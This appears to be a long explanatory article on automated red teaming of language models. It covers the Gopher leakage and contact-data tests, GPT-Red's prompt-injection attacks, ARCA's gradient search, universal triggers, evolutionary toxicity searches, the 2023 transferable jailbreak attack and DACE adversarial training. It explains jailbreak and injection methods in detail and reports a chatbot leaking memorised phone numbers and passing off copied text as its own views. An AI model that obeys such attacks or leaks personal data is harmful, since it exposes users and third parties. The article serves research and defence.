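For the leakage test, DeepMind searched the training data for text matching the chatbot's replies to the same half a million zero-shot questions. A reply counted as a leak if it shared 13 consecutive words with a training document, ignoring capitalization and any punctuation missing from the document. There were 1,709 matches, or 0.34% of all replies. In 821 cases, the 13 words occurred exactly once in the training data, so Gopher could repeat a passage even if it had not been widely copied.

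Nobody designed these questions to extract data. In 106 cases the question happened to ask for a quotation. The chatbot put the copied words in quotation marks in 393 replies, which would help an attacker spot them. When asked about influential books, it presented a list copied from someone's blog post as its own preferences.

Some of the 1,709 matches are probably coincidences, because 13 words is a much weaker standard than the 50 tokens that Nasr and colleagues later required, and the study did not compare the results with text that Gopher had never seen. "Once" also refers only to the exact wording, so near-copies elsewhere in the training data may have helped Gopher to memorise the passage.

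The match would miss a paraphrased private letter, and phone numbers are too short for it to detect, so Perez and colleagues ran separate tests for contact details. They changed the heading of the list so that the writer produced questions requesting a particular kind of personal data, generated 100,000 questions for each kind, and searched the replies for strings in the right format.

| | Replies containing one | Different ones | Found in training data | Found there exactly once | Not found there |
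|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers | 3,206 | 2,790 | 479 | 72 | 2,311 |
| Email addresses | 11,683 | 5,696 | 749 | 130 | 4,947 |
| US Social Security numbers | 1,006 | 825 | 32 | not reported | 793 |

Most of what the chatbot produced was therefore invented, or at least absent from the training data. It could still cause harm, because an invented phone number in a valid format may belong to a real person, who would then get the calls.

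About 200 of the 479 phone numbers in the training data were public helplines, such as those for suicide prevention, poison control or customer service. The chatbot sometimes gave these correctly, mostly when a number occurred more than 1,000 times in the training data. When a number occurred fewer than 100 times, the chatbot almost always gave it in the wrong context, for example by presenting a hospital's number as its own. People who ring a helpline by mistake can delay help for those who need it. Some of the 72 numbers that occurred only once were real people's mobile numbers.

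The email addresses were a similar mixture of obvious examples, companies' support addresses and real people's addresses. Of the 32 Social Security numbers, which Americans use for tax and banking, 31 appeared to be fakes that people had written as examples, and one may have been real. The address test produced one street address, which was apparently made up, and Perez and colleagues concluded that the risk of leaking street addresses was low.

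That conclusion holds only for the questions they asked and the formats they searched for. Their pattern for phone numbers matches the North American arrangement of three, three and four digits, so it would miss most foreign numbers and any number spelt out in words. Many of the questions were also about the chatbot's own details. An attacker would be more likely to ask about a named person, and the test gives little idea of how often that would succeed. In one case the model that wrote the questions did ask for the email address of a particular organisation or person and got it, perhaps because it was the same model as the target and had memorised some of the same text.

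The proposed fixes depend on recognising risky requests and replies. A developer can answer requests for quotations with a standard message, generate a new reply when the first contains uncredited training text, and block phone numbers that are rare in the training data. The last two require searching the training data, so they are easy for the developer but not for a company that only rents the model.

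### Automated red teaming in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still struggling to keep the questions varied. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (April 2026) reports that using reinforcement learning to train a small open-weight model as an attacker made it more successful, but its successful attacks were on average slightly less varied than those of the untrained model. An extra reward for variety helped in some runs and made others collapse. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) lists several other attempts, such as rewarding novelty or rewarding attacks that differ from earlier ones.

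Automated red teaming has also moved from listing faults to supplying training material. Perez and colleagues had suggested training the attacker and the target together, so each would improve against the other. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a large-scale version of this. The attacker, GPT-Red, is rewarded when it makes a defending model fail, and the defenders are rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of this kind, then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6.

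GPT-Red focuses mainly on *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read during a task, such as an email or a web page. In a test against the older GPT-5.1, it found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, while human red teamers found one in 13%. An early version of GPT-Red found that text made to resemble the model's own reasoning could fool GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. Such text fools GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. The Gopher study had no such before-and-after measurement.

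OpenAI also reports that only about 1 in 2,000 of the direct prompt injections that GPT-Red writes still work on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had trained on attacks from the same source, which makes this test easier to pass. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a better check for *jailbreaks*, adversarial prompts meant to get round safety training. Attacker models wrote all the prompts in one fixed set, but half came from an attacker whose output was not used in training. The set covers biological threats, violence and cybersecurity, but not insults or memorised text.

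The meaning of "data leak" has changed in this work. GPT-Red tests whether a model can be made to send a user's files or other sensitive data to an outsider, whereas the DeepMind loop looked for text stored in the model's weights. A defence against the first kind of leak may not prevent the second, because a model that ignores every hidden instruction can still recite a stranger's phone number in answer to a simple question.

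OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that attackers can't use the skills it has learned. This is more cautious than publishing an attack tool as free software, but it also prevents outsiders from using GPT-Red to check other companies' models. Anthropic also runs automated tests, and reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model in the company's "automated behavioral audit".

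### Whether developers still publish tests for both harms

Developers still publish tests for toxic output, but the tests have changed. Gopher's chatbot insulted people who had asked it something innocent. OpenAI now mainly tests whether a model will produce forbidden content in difficult conversations, many of them with users who want that content. Its report *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 0.982 for hate, which means that about 98% of the model's replies to a set of hard cases followed the company's rules. OpenAI chose those cases because earlier models had handled them badly, so the remaining 2% can't be compared with Gopher's 3.7%.

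That report doesn't cover harassment, the category closest to plain insults. OpenAI's April 2026 report on GPT-5.5 did, and the model scored 0.822 on the hard harassment cases, up from 0.706 for GPT-5.1. Roughly one in six of GPT-5.5's replies to those cases still broke the rules.

Tests for leaked training data are much rarer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) had a "personal-data" category, but it measured whether the model would comply with forbidden requests. A model can pass by refusing to look up someone's address and still reveal a memorised one unprompted elsewhere, as Gopher's chatbot did when it gave out other people's numbers as its own. The category belonged to an older set of tests that OpenAI planned to stop publishing because its models scored almost perfectly on them. In the August 2026 report, OpenAI says it filters personal information out of the training data, but the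 report does not measure how much the model has memorised.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, found the same imbalance across the industry. They scored what developers had published at the release of 186 models, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a test that readers could properly understand. The categories included sensitive content, which covers hate speech among other things, and privacy, which includes memorisation and leaks.

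| Developer | Sensitive content | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.0 | 1.27 |
| Anthropic | 1.33 | 0.11 |
| OpenAI | 1.29 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 0.45 | 0.0 |

The average privacy score was zero for the 22 models released between April and June 2025. It rose to 0.64 in the next quarter, when sensitive content scored 1.36. The scores reflect how much detail a developer published, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is safe or even that the test was sound. Google's lead on privacy fits the memorisation tests it has reported for its Gemma models.

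Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that companies "tend to be very focused on toxicity" because they worry about their reputations. An insulting chatbot attracts press coverage, while someone whose phone number has leaked may never find out. Reuel and colleagues also blame a lack of reliable methods for measuring privacy. This explanation is only partly convincing for memorisation, because canaries and text matching, though imperfect, have been available for years.

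Outside researchers can fill in some of what developers leave out, and on average their reports scored 2.64 for detail, against 0.77 for the developers' own. They can do this more easily for toxicity, which they can judge from a chatbot's replies, than for leaks, which they usually need the training data to confirm. The companies that sell the most widely used chatbots don't publish that data.

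## ARCA, a search for harmless prompts with toxic completions

In March 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon University released ARCA, an attack tool that searches for harmless-looking prompts that a language model completes with abusive text. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) ran it on GPT-2 and on GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters. Neither model had safety training. The researchers found hundreds of prompts that led GPT-2 to make toxic statements about celebrities, including one that made it call a former US president a child murderer. Jones and colleagues presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July.

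ARCA needs white-box access because it uses the gradients of the model under attack, whereas DeepMind's question writers learned only from the chatbot's replies. With this access, ARCA can search for one particular rare failure, and a successful search takes only seconds.

### Earlier searches guided by gradients

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used gradients to attack a classifier that sorted news articles into four topics. The classifier read text one character at a time, and the attack changed a few characters so that it chose the wrong topic. If J is the classifier's error, the estimated effect of replacing character a with character b at some position is

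change in J ≈ ∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a)

where each derivative measures how the error would respond to a little more of that character at that position. Running the classifier once forwards and once backwards gives this estimate for every position and every character. Without gradients, an attacker would have to run the classifier separately for every possible swap.

HotFlip changed about 4% of an article's characters on average, and people could still sort the altered articles almost as well as the originals. Because the attack was fast, Ebrahimi and colleagues could also generate altered articles throughout training and teach the classifier to label them correctly. This cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 69% and the classifier's error rate on ordinary articles from 8.3% to 7.7%. The attack program therefore also served as a partial defense, though the researchers considered the remaining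 failure rate unacceptable.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) extended the method to text generators in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They looked for a *universal trigger*, a short sequence of tokens that has the same effect in front of any input. For GPT-2, they wrote thirty racist statements and searched for six tokens that made such statements more likely. The resulting trigger was gibberish, but when they gave it to the smallest GPT-2 model, 63 of 100 samples were explicitly racist. The trigger contained the name of an ethnic group, but that name alone produced explicit racism in only 2% of samples.

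The same trigger worked on a GPT-2 model three times the size, where 58% of samples were explicitly racist. Finding a trigger takes white-box access and some expertise, but anyone can paste one in. Wallace and colleagues recognised that this makes attacks much easier, but they still printed the GPT-2 trigger and released their code. They left open who is responsible when a model produces something vile in response to a seemingly harmless input.

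### The auditing problem

A universal trigger makes a whole class of outputs more likely. Jones and colleagues wanted specific pairs, each consisting of a prompt x and the output o that the model gives in reply. They wrote the task as

maximise φ(x, o) subject to f(x) = o

Here f(x) is the model's completion of x under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. The auditor designs the score φ to describe the failure of interest. It can reward pairs of a harmless prompt and a toxic output, pairs of a French prompt and an English output, or any prompt that produces a chosen name. To test for another failure, the auditor writes a new φ and runs the same search.

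GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are more than 100 trillion possible three-token prompts, and very few of them produce the failure. Text is also *discrete*, so an attacker can't change a word slightly and see whether the error rises, as they could with the brightness of a pixel. Replacing one token can change the meaning of the whole prompt.

The condition f(x) = o causes a further difficulty because it is all or nothing. A prompt that almost makes the model produce o fails just as completely as a random one, so the search gets no hint that it is close. Jones and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a term that rewards partial progress:

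maximise φ(x, o) + λ log P(o | x)

The constant λ sets the weight given to the probability of the output. If P(o | x) is above one half, the condition is certain to hold. P(o | x) is the product of the output's token probabilities, so each token must also have a probability above one half, which makes it the most likely choice at its step. Much lower values of P(o | x) often suffice, since three tokens with a probability of 0.4 each give a product of only 0.064, but each may still be the most likely at its step.

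### How gradients rank candidate tokens

ARCA stands for Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent. *Coordinate ascent* means improving one position at a time while keeping the others fixed. The search starts with random tokens in both the prompt and the output. It replaces the first token with the best alternative it can find, moves to the next, and repeats the cycle until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

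Finding the best alternative exactly would mean running the model about 50,000 times for every replacement. Gradients provide a short cut. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its *embedding*, and the gradient shows how the score would respond to a small change in each number. Multiplying a token's embedding by the gradient, number by number, and adding up the results gives a rough score for that token:

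estimated score of token v = e(v) · gradient

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the gradient was (2, −1). A token with the embedding (3, 1) would get an estimate of 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, and one with (1, 2) would get 0, so the first looks more promising. A computer can calculate these estimates for the whole vocabulary in a single operation. They become unreliable for tokens far from where the gradient was calculated, so ARCA uses them only to shortlist 32 tokens and then computes the true score of each.

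HotFlip and the universal triggers used almost the same shortlist, but it works badly when the output is part of the search. A model processes a token to predict what comes after it, so the gradient at an output token reflects how that token affects later ones, not how likely the token itself was after the words before it. For the last output token, this gradient is zero, so a ranking based on it can't distinguish a natural final word from one the model would never produce.

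ARCA deals with this by splitting the probability in two. When it considers putting token v in position i of an output with n tokens,

log P(o | x) = log P(o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, v | x) + log P(oᵢ₊₁, …, oₙ | x, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, v)

The first part covers the output up to and including v. ARCA can calculate it exactly for every candidate by running the model once, because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. The second part covers the tokens after v. ARCA uses gradients to approximate this part and φ, then adds the exact and approximate values to rank the candidates. Prompt tokens have no exact part, because the prompt doesn't have to be likely under the model, so ARCA ranks them using gradients alone.

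ARCA also averages the gradients at 32 randomly chosen tokens, whereas earlier methods used the gradient at the token currently in place. Jones and colleagues suspected that averaging makes the estimate less erratic and more accurate across the whole vocabulary. They didn't prove this, but averaging did improve the results.

### How the toxicity score works

To find harmless prompts with toxic completions, the researchers used a classifier to estimate the probability p that each token is toxic. The score is

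φ(x, o) = Σ log(1 − p(xᵢ)) + Σ log p(oᵢ)

with the first sum over the prompt's tokens and the second over the output's. The highest possible score is zero, which would require a perfectly harmless prompt and a certainly toxic output. The table gives three invented cases, using natural logarithms.

| Toxicity of the three prompt tokens | Toxicity of the output token | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.8 | −0.24 |
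| 0.005, 0.005, 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.93 |
| 0.005, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.05 | −3.01 |

In the first case, each prompt token contributes −0.005 and the output token contributes −0.22. Raising one prompt token's toxicity to 0.5 lowers the total by a further 0.69, although the output is as toxic as before. A prompt token with a toxicity of 0.99 would contribute −4.6. The search therefore favours innocent-looking prompts, because an obvious insult in the prompt lowers the total by more than a more toxic output is likely to raise it.

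A pair counted as a success if every prompt token was below 0.01 and at least one output token was above 0.5. Only the first case passes. This test is looser than the score, which penalises every mild word in the output. An output with one token at 0.8 and another at 0.01 passes, but its score is about −4.8.

Jones and colleagues scored the toxicity of each token separately because, when they used a neural classifier on the whole text, the search found text that fooled the classifier without being toxic. Adding up fixed token scores is harder to exploit, but it ignores combinations, so a prompt counts as "non-toxic" in this study as long as no single token looks toxic. Several of the published prompts put a celebrity's name next to the word "underage", which evidently passes as harmless on its own. Few readers would find such a prompt innocent, or be very surprised that GPT-2 continued it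 with something sexual.

### Tests on GPT-2 and GPT-J

In the first test, the researchers chose an output and searched for a prompt that would produce it. The outputs were short toxic comments from a public collection of remarks on news articles, each judged toxic by at least half of its human raters. There were 68 outputs of one token, 332 of two and 592 of three. The researchers compared ARCA with AutoPrompt, which ranks tokens with a single gradient, and GBDA, which searches over blends of tokens and converts the result to real tokens at the end. In a similar test, each output was the name of one of the 100 US senators.

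| Model and target output | ARCA | AutoPrompt | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, toxic comments of three tokens (normalised) | 58% | 29% | 4% |
| GPT-2, senators' names | 72% | 58% | 5% or less |
| GPT-2, senators' names, lower-case prompts only | 55% | 30% | 5% or less |
| GPT-J, senators' names | 58% | 50% | 5% or less |
| GPT-J, senators' names, lower-case prompts only | 41% | 26% | 5% or less |

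The figures in the first row are *normalised*, meaning they leave out any comment for which no run of any method found a prompt. Some of those comments may be impossible to produce, because no prompt makes them the model's most likely continuation. Others may have been too hard for all three methods, in which case the normalised rate overstates the methods' success. Without the adjustment, even ARCA failed more often than it succeeded on three-token comments. On toxic comments from GPT-J, ARCA again did better than the other methods in almost every case.

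When the output is fixed, ARCA's exact term does not affect the ranking, and ARCA outperformed AutoPrompt because it averaged the gradients. The exact term mattered when the search chose the prompt and output together. In that test, ARCA reliably found non-toxic prompts with toxic completions on both models, while AutoPrompt never found any.

Some of the prompts for senators' names revealed false or outdated information, such as the wrong state for a senator, but others had no sensible connection with the person. A name found by such a search is therefore weak evidence of a privacy leak. Cooper and colleagues later found the same problem with whole sentences.

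Many of the prompts were gibberish. To get more readable ones, Jones and colleagues added a reward for low perplexity and fixed the first few words, for example to a celebrity's name followed by "is a". Prompts found on GPT-J were more natural than those found on GPT-2 even without this reward. The researchers suggested that audits may become more informative as models improve. More natural prompts would also help an attacker, since a filter that looks for gibberish would miss them.

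### Whether the prompts work on GPT-3

OpenAI offered its larger model GPT-3 only as an online service at the time, so ARCA couldn't attack it directly. Jones and colleagues instead took 100 random three-token prompts that had made GPT-2 produce two-token toxic comments and entered them into GPT-3. About 20 still produced toxic text. Half produced the same first token as on GPT-2, but only four produced the identical output.

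With only 100 prompts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 29%. The study also lacks a comparison with similar prompts that didn't come from the search. Fragments of angry internet comments might lead GPT-3 to produce abuse fairly often anyway, in which case transfer would account for only part of the 20%.

Even so, an attacker doesn't need a high success rate. If each prompt had an independent 20% chance of working, trying ten would give an attacker an 89% chance of at least one success. The real chance is likely to be lower because prompts found on the same small model probably share weaknesses, but trying another hundred takes very little effort.

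### Testing the case for publication

Jones and colleagues published their code along with pages of prompts and outputs. They acknowledged that adversaries could use the tool, but judged this risk "outweighed by the added transparency and potential for pre-deployment fixes". They added that developers could also use the tool to postpone an unsafe release.

ARCA needs white-box access to a model. Before release, the developer normally has the weights and outsiders don't, so the developer can search for failures first. That advantage disappears once an open-weight model is released, because attackers can then run the same search. Keeping a commercial model's weights secret only partly protects it, because prompts found on another model can transfer to it.

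The harm from these prompts also seems small. The outputs were a few tokens long, and somebody who wants to insult a celebrity can write the insult faster by hand. An attacker might use a harmless-looking prompt to get past a filter on users' inputs, or to embarrass a company with a screenshot of its product. Neither adds much to the abuse already online, so the researchers' judgement looks right for ARCA as tested. That judgement would need a new justification if the target outputs were long, dangerous instructions, and within months other researchers had used gradient-guided search to attack safety-trained chatbots.

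The claim about fixes has less support, because the study didn't try to repair either model. The best evidence comes from HotFlip, where training on the attacks helped a small classifier but left it vulnerable in most cases. A developer could instead use φ to filter out high-scoring outputs. Jones and colleagues argue against relying on such a filter because it blocks harmless text with a high score, which can affect particular groups most, and misses toxic text with a low score. It also slows every reply. In an audit, false alarms matter less because a person can discard them, and a few real examples can alert the developer to a wider problem that the score only partly captures.

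An audit that finds no failures proves very little, however. The researchers list "certifying that a model does not have a failure mode" among the tasks they left unsolved. An auditor using AutoPrompt to look for non-toxic prompts with toxic completions would have found none on either model and might have declared both safe, although ARCA found many. A stronger search may likewise find failures where ARCA finds none. ARCA also considers only one prompt and one output at a time, so it can't find failures that build up over a conversation, like those in DeepMind's test.

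### Black-box successors

ARCA could not audit a model available only through an online service, a limitation Jones and colleagues also listed as future work. *CALM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used black-box access to pursue two of ARCA's goals, producing senators' names and producing toxic completions about them. It used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 to write prompts. As in DeepMind's version, the reward depended on the target model's reply, and a penalty kept GPT-2 close to its starting point.

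The addition is a curiosity bonus, meant to stop the writer from repeating itself. A small network learns to match the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. Its error is low on tokens it has seen often and high on unfamiliar ones, so the error measures how new a token is. CALM multiplies two such errors, one based on everything the writer has produced and the other on its latest batch, and rewards the writer for tokens with a high product.

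CALM scored over 80% on the toxicity goal, well ahead of an adaptation of DeepMind's method, after about 15,000 queries to Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. GPT-2 is far smaller than its target, and the experiments ran on a single graphics card, so an attacker could afford this. However, a commercial service might notice 15,000 unusual queries from one customer.

Zheng and colleagues counted a reply as toxic if it contained any word from a fixed list. They chose a list because attackers can fool neural classifiers, much as Jones and colleagues had found. But a list can't distinguish abuse from a report of abuse. In one of their examples, Llama-3-8B was given a prompt that already mentioned groping, and it described a person who has spoken out against sexual harassment. The sentence is false about the senator it names, but few readers would call it abusive. The 80% overstates how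 often CALM produced real abuse, and the paper gives no way to estimate by how much.

Other researchers have used evolutionary search instead of gradients. EvoTox, the tool in *How Toxic Can You Get?*, starts with a harmful question and has a language model rephrase it in five ways, each aimed at a kind of abuse such as racism or sexism. It sends all five to the target, keeps the one whose reply gets the highest toxicity score from Perspective API, and repeats this for ten generations. A full search takes only 50 queries, which would be hard to spot among a normal customer's traffic.

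EvoTox produced more toxic replies than random questions or published jailbreaks on four models with 7 to 671 billion parameters. AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreaks that make the target agree to a request, got the fewest refusals, but the replies were much less toxic than those EvoTox produced. A model can agree to answer without being abusive, so a test that only counts refusals can be a poor guide to toxicity.

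Thirty psychologists and psychotherapists also checked this study's results by rating a sample of replies from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic). Replies to the original questions averaged 1.6, and replies to the evolved ones averaged 4.5. The raters agreed only moderately, and all of them were Western European, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be an artefact of the classifier. The result does not show that the models insult innocent users, because EvoTox starts with questions about causing harm and makes them worse, whereas ARCA penalises any prompt that contains a toxic word.

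*ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) evolves a population of prompts. Its software changes single words, inserts negations, translates prompts into Hindi and back, or merges two prompts into one. Small edits were the most efficient. The prompt-writing model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused or gave an unusable answer to only 5% of requests for an antonym, compared with 44% of requests for a new prompt based on the ten most toxic so far. The model's safety training hinders the attacker. The EvoTox experiments suggest an easy way around this, since the attacks worked better when an uncensored model did the rephrasing.

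In the same study, Shelar and Desell tested transfer in more detail than the GPT-3 test did. They took 437 of the most successful prompts evolved on Llama 3.1 8B and tried them on six other open-weight models. The average toxicity score was 0.34 on the original model and between 0.16 and 0.24 on the others, a drop of 30% to 54%. One of the smaller Llama models refused 44% of the prompts, while Qwen 2.5 7B refused none. Part of the drop is probably due to how the researchers chose the prompts. They used the score on a single reply, and some of those scores were high by chance, so the average would probably have fallen even on a second try with the original model.

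Evolutionary search can also get stuck on one theme, as DeepMind's question writer did. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) describes a version of ToxSearch that sorts similar prompts into "species" and keeps several species alive at once. In five runs, its highest toxicity score was about 0.73, compared with 0.47 for the original ToxSearch, and its prompts covered more topics. Both versions ran for 50 generations. Five months later, *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) limited both versions to about 1,000 scored replies and ran each seven times. Their peak scores were then about the same, so the large gain in the first study may have come from chance or from more attempts. Splitting the work among four processes made the search 3.2 times as fast with no measurable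 loss in peak toxicity, which could help both attackers and auditors.

EvoTox and every version of ToxSearch rely on Perspective API, so their users will need another classifier once it closes.

Shelar and Desell were more cautious about publication than Jones and colleagues. Citing dual-use concerns, they left the collected prompts out of their public code and offered them separately, under controlled access, for legitimate research. This stops casual copying of prompts that still work on several models, but anyone able to run the public code can evolve a new set on an ordinary open-weight model.

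## The public release of attack code against safety-trained chatbots

On 27 July 2023, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety and Google DeepMind published an attack on ChatGPT and its competitors, along with the code to run it. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) describes an automated search for adversarial prompts that defeated safety training and often transferred to commercial chatbots. By trying several prompts on each harmful request, the researchers got 87% of the requests past GPT-3.5 and nearly half past GPT-4, but only about 2% past Claude 2.

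The researchers wrote that it was right to disclose the work "in full", but Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that they published some of their prompts and withheld others to limit misuse. In a later talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, Wang, Zou and colleagues said they had released the paper, the code and some example prompts. As with ToxSearch, withholding prompts can't have achieved much once the code was public. The code has also become easier to use. According to Ecosyste.ms' *LLM Attacks*, a copy of the project's public description, the code has a permissive MIT licence, and the team added a faster version in August 2024.

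### The reasons for publishing

Zou and colleagues argued that the technique was easy to implement, that similar ones were already in the literature, and that any dedicated team would eventually have found it. They added that people were already sharing handwritten jailbreaks, so the technique would add little harm "for the time being".

The technique is simple and differs only slightly from AutoPrompt, one of the older tools that ARCA had outperformed. Yet in a test where an open-weight chatbot had to output an exact harmful sentence, the new attack succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. A technique that is easy to copy can still be hard to come up with. If a competent programmer could rebuild the attack from the paper, the people who gained most from the code were those who couldn't, including busy defenders as well as unskilled attackers. Simplicity is therefore a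 better reason for publishing the finding than for releasing ready-to-run code.

Similar methods were known, but they were not known to work against chatbots. The same paper concludes that most existing attacks had "explicitly failed" against safety-trained models. In June 2023, anyone who had read the earlier research had good reason to think that automated search didn't work on these models. Publication showed both attackers and defenders that it did. Knowing this is useful even without the code, because a team then knows where to focus its effort.

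It seems likely that a dedicated team would have found the attack anyway, although nobody can test this. ARCA's code had been public for four months, and Zou and colleagues thought that a version of their attack built on ARCA would probably work even better. But this argument applies only to people with skill and patience. Someone who wants a chatbot to write threats to an ex-partner is probably not part of such a team, and would not have developed the attack alone.

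The existence of handwritten jailbreaks is the best of the four reasons. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that people still outperform software at finding the worst failures, so the code did not give attackers their most effective method. But Zou and colleagues themselves stress on the project's website that handwritten jailbreaks take a lot of effort and that companies can often patch them easily, whereas their software can produce a virtually unlimited number. The added harm was small mainly because chatbots could do little damage in 2023. Wang and colleagues say in the talk that having a chatbot "say mean things to you isn't that harmful", but that the same weakness in a system that acts by itself "gets pretty scary".

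Publishing an attack still adds little harm when it only makes a chatbot produce insults. But many models now send emails and change files for their users, and an adversarial prompt can make them do this in ways that harm the user. A researcher who publishes an attack in 2026 therefore needs a new argument for why the added harm is small.

### What advance notice achieved

Zou and colleagues shared their results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication. According to Metz, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic heard about the methods "earlier in the week", which gave them a few days at most. Software companies often get months to fix a flaw. The programmer Simon Willison tried one of the printed prompts on ChatGPT on the day of publication and reported that it worked exactly as described (Willison, 2023).

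The companies then blocked the published prompts, but Knight (2023) reported in *Wired* that they hadn't found a way to block such attacks in general. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, sent Knight new prompts that worked on both ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and said the team had "thousands of these". A longer delay would have protected ChatGPT's users from copied prompts on the first day, but it may not have produced a general fix, since nobody knew of one.

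Advance notice is even less useful for open-weight models, because the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. Two of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, whose AI Safety Newsletter partly blamed the attack on Meta's decision to release its model's weights. The newsletter argued that studying the open model had made it possible to design attacks that also worked on closed ones. If so, keeping the attack code secret would not have stopped people who could write their own from doing the same.

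### Shared benchmarks

Along with the code, the researchers released a test set of 500 examples of harmful sentences and requests. The sentences, many of them threats, test directly for toxic output, because the attack succeeds only if the model produces the exact words. Wang and colleagues reported success on 88% of the sentences with Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot, and 57% with Meta's Llama 2. The set does not test for memorised text.

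HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, is now one of the most widely used sets for comparing attacks and defences on the same requests. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) tried 320 of its requests on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. When each request was reworded by an ordinary language model and sent once, none succeeded on Claude and 1.9% did on GPT-5.5. With the most effective combination of search software and an attacker model trained for the purpose, the rates were 15% and 21%.

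These rates are far lower than the 87% for GPT-3.5 in 2023, but the requests and attacks were different, and the new test couldn't include the 2023 attack because it needs the model's weights. A filter also rejected blatantly harmful prompts before they reached GPT-5.5. Developers have clearly made commercial chatbots harder to attack, but these figures don't show how much published attacks contributed to that.

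Rando and colleagues give more reasons to be cautious about such comparisons. Companies update their models unannounced, often by training them against a newly reported attack, so two researchers may be testing different systems under the same name. Many studies also use a language model to decide whether a reply is harmful, and some of these judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is useless.

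### Training on the attacks

*Adversarial training* means training a model to respond properly to the attacks that a search has found. Zou and colleagues called it the obvious next step, but asked whether it would protect a model against slightly different attacks and whether the model would keep its other abilities. Yu and colleagues have since given a partial answer for three small open-weight models.

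In their method, DACE, an attacker model rewrites harmful requests, a defender model answers them, and a classifier judges the answers. The two models take turns training. Without safeguards, the attacker tends to settle on a few tricks, as DeepMind's question writer did, so DACE rewards it for using neglected combinations of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack. The defender also loses its resistance to older attacks unless it keeps training on them, so DACE stores successful attacks and mixes them into its later training.

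The store keeps a running estimate of how dangerous each attack still is. If the attack has succeeded s times and failed f times, then

estimated danger = (1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

A new attack enters with one success and an estimate of 2/3. One refusal lowers the estimate to 1/2, and a second lowers it to 2/5. DACE deletes an attack only when its estimate is below 0.45 and it has had more than two trials, so a single chance refusal isn't enough. The counts also shrink by a tenth each round, so old evidence matters less as the defender changes.

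The table shows the share of HarmBench attacks that succeeded. SmoothLLM is an earlier defence that makes small random changes to each prompt to disrupt attacks like the 2023 attack. AutoDAN-Turbo is the successor to AutoDAN.

| Model and defence | Zou and colleagues' attack | AutoDAN | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no added defence | 43.9% | 47.8% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SmoothLLM | 20.0% | 62.2% | 70.3% |
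| Qwen2.5 7B, DACE | 10.3% | 22.2% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no added defence | 20.6% | 34.7% | 59.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SmoothLLM | 11.9% | 41.9% | 66.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DACE | 2.2% | 7.2% | 22.8% |

DACE did not train on any of these three attacks, so the improvement carried over to unfamiliar ones. The training also did little to reduce the models' usefulness. Qwen scored about 73% on a test of general knowledge and answered 94% of a set of harmless questions both before and after training. The share of harmless questions Llama answered fell from 90.8% to 89.4%.

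The protection is still far from complete. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded against the trained Qwen model more than 40% of the time. When an attacker could spread a request over a conversation and try ten strategies, 79.1% of requests succeeded, compared with 94.9% before training. Each figure in the table comes from a single training run. Yu and colleagues report near-zero success rates on some other tests, but the judge in those tests was the classifier that had rewarded the defender during training. They warn that success rates are higher under other judges.

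None of these results separates abuse from other harmful content or measures memorisation. DACE covers 12 kinds of harm, but not sexual content.

Adversarial training needs attacks, but the attacks don't have to be public. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, which it has not released. Published code matters more to universities and small developers that can't build such a system.

### Open testing software

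Garak, the free attack tool that NVIDIA maintains, came out six weeks before the 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues. According to the encyclopedia article *Garak (software)*, Leon Derczynski developed it during a sabbatical at the University of Washington and released it on 13 June 2023. Its probes now include the attack from the paper, so developers can easily check for that weakness without setting up the original code.

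The same article lists Microsoft, Cisco and the security company Trend Micro among those recommending garak. In *Don't Drive Blind*, a training video for developers published by the software company Red Hat, Aracan shows how to run garak before putting a model into service. The video uses GPT-2 to demonstrate what can go wrong in a model without safety training.

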